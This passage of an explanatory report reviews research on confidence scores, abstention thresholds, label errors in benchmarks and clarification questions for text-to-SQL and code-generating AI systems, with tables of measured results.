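*AUROC* measures this ranking as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose two right answers score 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2. The right answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. Halving every score would ruin the calibration but leave the AUROC unchanged.

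### Comparing scores on SQL

Richardson compared several scores on 800 BIRD questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote eight queries for each, and the system answered with the most common one, which was right 45.1% of the time.

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Whether the query runs and returns rows | 0.50 |
| Agreement among the results | 0.61 |
| Token probabilities | 0.67 |
| Agreement among the queries' text | 0.68 |
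| GPT-4o's judgment | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6's judgment | 0.78 |
| Both judgments combined | 0.82 |

Two models read the question and the query and estimated the probability that the query was right. This is a form of direct critique that gives a probability instead of a verdict. Combining the two models' scores helped because they were only moderately correlated (0.43). The combined score was also well calibrated, with an average gap of 0.03 between the estimated probability and the actual share of correct queries.

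Giving the judge the table structure along with the question and query left its AUROC at about 0.69, while adding BIRD's hints about the data raised it to 0.72.

*Confidence Estimation for Text-to-SQL in Large Language Models* (Entezari Maleki, Pourreza and Rafiei, 2025) found that when a model's probabilities were hidden, the best confidence scores were based on agreement among the queries it generated. When the probabilities were available, the best scores took SQL's structure into account. Running the queries improved both kinds of score.

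A company can also train a small model on its own labelled queries. Richardson's trained judges reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.80 on databases they had seen in training, but only about 0.66 to 0.67 on new ones. Training on more databases, using a larger model and learning from a stronger judge's explanations did not close the gap. On familiar databases, though, a small trained classifier was more useful than GPT-4o. With a target of no more than 20% of given answers being wrong, it could answer 21% of the questions, compared with 9% for GPT-4o's judgment and 1% for agreement.

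### Choosing a threshold

*Conformal risk control* is a way to set the threshold so that the expected rate of answering wrongly is at most a chosen target. It needs a set of past questions whose answers someone has marked right or wrong.

Let *n* be the number of labelled questions, *k* the number that the system would answer wrongly at a given threshold, and *α* the target. The method picks the lowest threshold that keeps:

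(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ *α*

The added 1 in the numerator allows for a wrong answer to the next question. With 99 labelled questions and a target of 10%, the system may answer at most nine of them wrongly, since (9 + 1) / (99 + 1) is exactly 10%. With eight labelled questions, the system must decline everything, because even with no wrong answers the result is (0 + 1) / (8 + 1), or 11%.

The guarantee doesn't require the score to be calibrated or even informative. A poor score only means the system has to decline more questions. But the guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same mix as the labelled ones. Thresholds that Kotte set on one dataset exceeded their targets in 14 of 16 cases when used on another. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't fix this.

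The guarantee is also weaker than it may sound, because abstentions count as zero loss. Suppose the manager's team asks 1,000 questions, and the system answers 500 and gets 100 wrong. The risk is 100 out of 1,000, which meets a target of 10%. But 100 of the 500 answers that people received were wrong, or 20%. If none of the wrong answers carried a warning:

silent-error rate = risk / share of questions answered

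A company that wants at most 10% of delivered answers to be wrong needs to control that rate directly.

### How many questions a system must decline

Kotte gives a minimum for how often a system must decline if it is to keep errors among its answers at or below a target. If *μ* is the error rate when it answers everything and *α* is the target:

minimum abstention rate = (*μ* − *α*) / (1 − *α*)

To reduce the error rate among its answers from 30% to 10%, a system must decline at least 0.20 / 0.90, or about 22%, of questions. This minimum assumes a perfect confidence score, which lets the system decline only questions it would get wrong. Out of 100 questions, it would get 30 wrong. If it declines 20 of those, 10 of the remaining 80 answers are wrong, which is 12.5%. It has to decline just over 22 to reach 10%, because each abstention also reduces the number of answers. If the target applied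 to all 100 questions, with abstentions not counted as errors, declining 20 would be enough.

Real scores also reject right answers, so they need far more abstentions. Richardson's system was wrong on 54.9% of the questions when it answered all of them. With both judges and an error target of 30%, it answered 27% of the questions in a held-out test, and 24% of those answers were wrong. Kotte's formula gives a minimum abstention rate of about 41% for that result, but the system declined 73%. When agreement was the score, no threshold met the target, because too many answers were wrong even where the model was most consistent.

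### A 10% certificate with up to 20% risk

Conformal risk control treats the labels on past answers as correct. In September 2026, Liu and colleagues tested what happens when those labels are wrong. Four models, with 14 or 32 billion parameters, each wrote 50 queries for each of the 508 Spider-Realistic questions in each of three runs. The researchers set the threshold on half of the questions with a target risk of 10%, measured the risk on the other half, and repeated this over 200 random splits.

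The labels came from two sources. The first was the usual comparison of each answer with the reference query on the benchmark's single database. The second was the test suites built by Zhong and colleagues, which required the two queries to agree on that database and on 24 to 59 others. Two SQL experts also judged the answers of two models from one run.

The table shows the measured risk when the researchers had set the threshold with the single-database labels.

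| Model | By the single database | By the test suite | By the experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XiYan-32B | 9.8% | 13.0% | 20.0% |
| Kwai-32B | 9.8% | 20.0% | 17.2% |
| Kwai-14B | 10.0% | 18.1% | Not judged |
| Omni-32B | 9.5% | 19.0% | Not judged |

Every certificate's risk limit held when checked against its own labels, but the experts found risk of about twice the limit for XiYan-32B and 1.7 times the limit for Kwai-32B. Because these two models still answered about 97% and 91% of the questions, respectively, roughly 21% and 19% of their answers were wrong.

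Part of the problem is that some wrong queries pass when they are tested on a single database. But a stricter test didn't match the experts' figures either. Its figures were seven points lower than the experts' for XiYan-32B and three points higher for Kwai-32B.

The test suite accepted some wrong answers and rejected some correct ones. Of the answers it accepted, the experts judged 17.7% of XiYan's and 15.1% of Kwai's to be wrong. Of the answers it rejected, they judged only about 37% of XiYan's and 36% of Kwai's to be wrong. Of 521 answers that passed on the single database but failed the suite, the study's AI reviewer classed only 26% as real errors. From a separate check by two other experts, the researchers estimated that 17.5% of the benchmark's questions have a faulty reference query.

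The expert judgments are fairly strong evidence. The two experts did not see the reference query, the confidence score or either set of labels, and they had to run each query before judging it. They judged 1,028 distinct answers and agreed on whether the answer was right for 97.9% of them. But they judged answers from only two models on one benchmark, and all four models in the study come from the Qwen family.

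Using the test suite both to group the queries and to set the threshold reduced the risk. By the experts' judgment, it fell to about 17.6% for XiYan-32B and 12.6% for Kwai-32B, both still above the target. Nearly all of the reduction came from declining more questions. The system chose the same query as before 97% of the time, but the share of questions answered fell by 14 to 17 percentage points for three of the four models.

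Liu and colleagues also tried five other confidence scores, including two based on token probabilities. The risk measured by the test suite was still 1.1 to 2.1 times the target. A different score changes which questions the system declines, but it can't correct the labels used to set the threshold.

The labels also made agreement look like a better confidence score than it was. When the single database was used both to group the queries and to mark them, the AUROC was 0.85 for Kwai-32B and 0.67 for XiYan-32B. On the answers where the experts agreed with each other, it was 0.63 and 0.56. The usual evaluation is partly circular, because two queries that differ in meaning but return the same result on that database go in the same group and get the same mark.

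A company would face the same problem with its own labels. If an analyst grades revenue answers against a dashboard that ignores refunds, the certificate limits how often the agent disagrees with the dashboard, but not how often it fails to give revenue after refunds.

### Irrelevant questions and wrong queries

A *selective classifier* is a small statistical model that uses the confidence score to decide whether to answer. Somov and Tutubalina (2025), in *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems*, tested several with T5, Llama 3 and GPT-4, all of which are now old models. For the models they trained themselves, the score came from the point in the query where the model was least certain, meaning that it spread its probability most widely over possible next tokens.

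The best classifier caught 80% of the errors on average, but 36% of the queries it rejected were correct. On tests where the databases or query structures differed from those in training, users received a correct query for only one or two out of five requests.

Results were better on EHRSQL, a benchmark of questions about hospital records, where the test questions were more like the training ones. With some models, only 10% of the rejected queries were right. EHRSQL also includes questions that the database can't answer, and the classifier was more likely to catch these than wrong queries for answerable questions. The models were fairly confident when they misread a relevant question. In the shop, such a system would be better at declining a question about staff birthdays than at catching the $500 error.

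Somov and Tutubalina found that wrong queries didn't have lower confidence when they were longer or used more tables and columns, although they had expected this. A company therefore can't assume that the score will drop when a query becomes harder to check by hand.

A system can also decline without a score, by following rules about what it needs before it can answer. In a small test by Ahmed with 21 invented questions, one agent stopped when a customer's name matched several records, a measure had no definition or a join was invalid. It gave no confidently wrong answers, while an agent that ran every query directly gave eight. The two agents were equally accurate on the questions both answered. Both received each request already broken into its parts, so the test doesn't show how well a model would recognise an ambiguous request by itself.

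### Confidence in generated code

Agreement is harder to measure for code, because two programs can look different and do the same thing, or look almost the same and behave differently. In the shipping example, `total > 50` and `total >= 50` differ by one character but charge different amounts on a $50 order.

*Functional Entropy* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence scores on 1,711 problems in Python, Java and SQL, using five models from OpenAI and Google. Each model wrote one main answer and 10 more for comparison. Methods designed for ordinary language failed because the software that compared the answers couldn't distinguish programs that behaved differently, so it put most of them in one group.

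The researchers instead asked another model whether two programs would give the same output for every valid input. The simplest score was the share of the 10 extra programs that matched the main one. In Python, its AUROC was 0.83 to 0.87, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 for the best score based on token probabilities. Scores of this kind performed best in 11 of the 15 combinations of model and benchmark.

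These results are better than those agreement achieved in Richardson's test on BIRD, but the models and problems were different. Many of the Python problems come from programming contests, where problems are described much more completely than in a manager's question. If a description is ambiguous, all 11 programs can be based on the same misreading. For Python and Java, a program also counted as correct if it passed its tests, so some wrong programs probably counted as correct.

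Ribeiro and Devanbu tested whether internal states could help a model pick the one correct program out of four. They used four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and 457 difficult tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark.

| How the model chose | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 5–6% |
| Stated confidence on a seven-step scale | 25–38% |
| Judging each program true or false | 24–41% |
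| Internal states | 50–56% |

A random choice would be right about a quarter of the time, so choosing by token probability did much worse than chance, possibly because the three wrong programs came from other AI models while the right one was the benchmark's reference solution. A model may assign higher probabilities to code written by other models.

Internal states worked much less reliably when the researchers learned the direction from different programming tasks, with accuracy ranging from 12% to 48%. The method also only ranks programs against each other, so using it to decide when to decline to answer would require a threshold and labelled examples, as with any other score.

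### Asking the user

When a request has two reasonable meanings, the system can ask which one the user intends. Asking can lead to a correct answer where the system would otherwise have declined or been wrong, but each question takes the user's time.

*Beyond Correctness* (Li, Gong et al., 2026) measured both effects with Claude Opus 4.8. A second copy of the model played the user and answered from a description of what the task required. The main test had 171 database tasks, each missing 3.6 details on average. The researchers kept only tasks that the agent could solve once it had all the details.

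The agent got 22.8% of the tasks right without asking any questions. When it could ask freely, it asked 2.3 questions per task and got 74.3% right. When it was told how many questions to ask, its accuracy rose from 64.9% with two questions to 88.9% with ten.

About half of the questions in the ten-question version were needless. On average, 4.8 were about a missing detail that mattered, 2.9 were about something unimportant, and 1.8 were ones the user couldn't answer. The useful ones mostly came early. A sales manager who had to answer ten questions for each figure might reasonably go back to asking an analyst.

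Asking the agent to plan its questions first didn't fully solve this. It planned 4.1 questions on average but asked only 3.3, often because a few answers had made it confident enough to skip the rest. Li and colleagues therefore built PlanPool, which keeps the questions in a list outside the conversation. The agent can add or drop questions, but it can't submit a query until the list is empty.

| | Asks freely | PlanPool |
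|---|---|---|
| Questions per task | 2.3 | 4.2 |
| Right answers | 74.3% | 81.3% |
| Right, but with a missing detail it never asked about | 40.4% | 32.2% |
| Wrong, with a missing detail it never asked about | 17.0% | 8.2% |
| Wrong, after asking about every missing detail | 8.7% | 10.5% |

PlanPool halved the wrong answers that involved an unasked question. But it didn't reduce the wrong answers that remained after the agent had asked about everything, so clarification doesn't replace checking the query. On another set of 225 tasks, PlanPool asked an average of 3.6 questions instead of 2.0, and accuracy stayed at 67.1%. Right answers that depended on a guess are also a concern, because another user might have meant something else by the same words.

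Some ambiguities don't affect the answer, and a system can find these by running the possible queries before asking the user. *AskWise* (Liang, Mei and Fan, 2026) gives an example with three completed orders worth $60, $10 and $30, and a pending order whose amount is blank. The total is $100 whether or not "revenue" includes pending orders, because SUM skips the blank. If the pending order turns out to be worth $50, the total is $150 with it and $100 without it, so the system needs to ask which one the user means. It has no reason to ask if the order turns out to be worth nothing, since both totals are still $100.

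AskWise runs each reading of the question on each plausible version of the data. It asks about a choice only when changing that choice alone changes the answer, and it stops once all the remaining combinations give the same answer.

Liang and colleagues tested AskWise on 120 yes-or-no tasks with simulated sales data. Each task had four open choices, one about the meaning of the question and three about possible duplicate records. Asking about all four every time gave the right answers, but 79% of the questions made no difference. AskWise was also always right and asked fewer than one question per task on average. Choosing one combination without asking gave the wrong answer in 30% of cases. To ask fewer questions, AskWise ran 13 or 14 of the 16 possible combinations, which could be slow or expensive on a large database.

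Checking only the current data would miss some questions worth asking. In a separate test, Liang and colleagues took 1,206 pairs of queries that represented different readings of a question and swapped two values in one column of the data. In 424 pairs, the queries gave the same result before the swap and different results after it.

The perfect score on the sales tasks also depended on a simulated user who always answered truthfully and a list that always included the intended reading. As with QueryProof, the system can't ask about a reading that isn't on the list.
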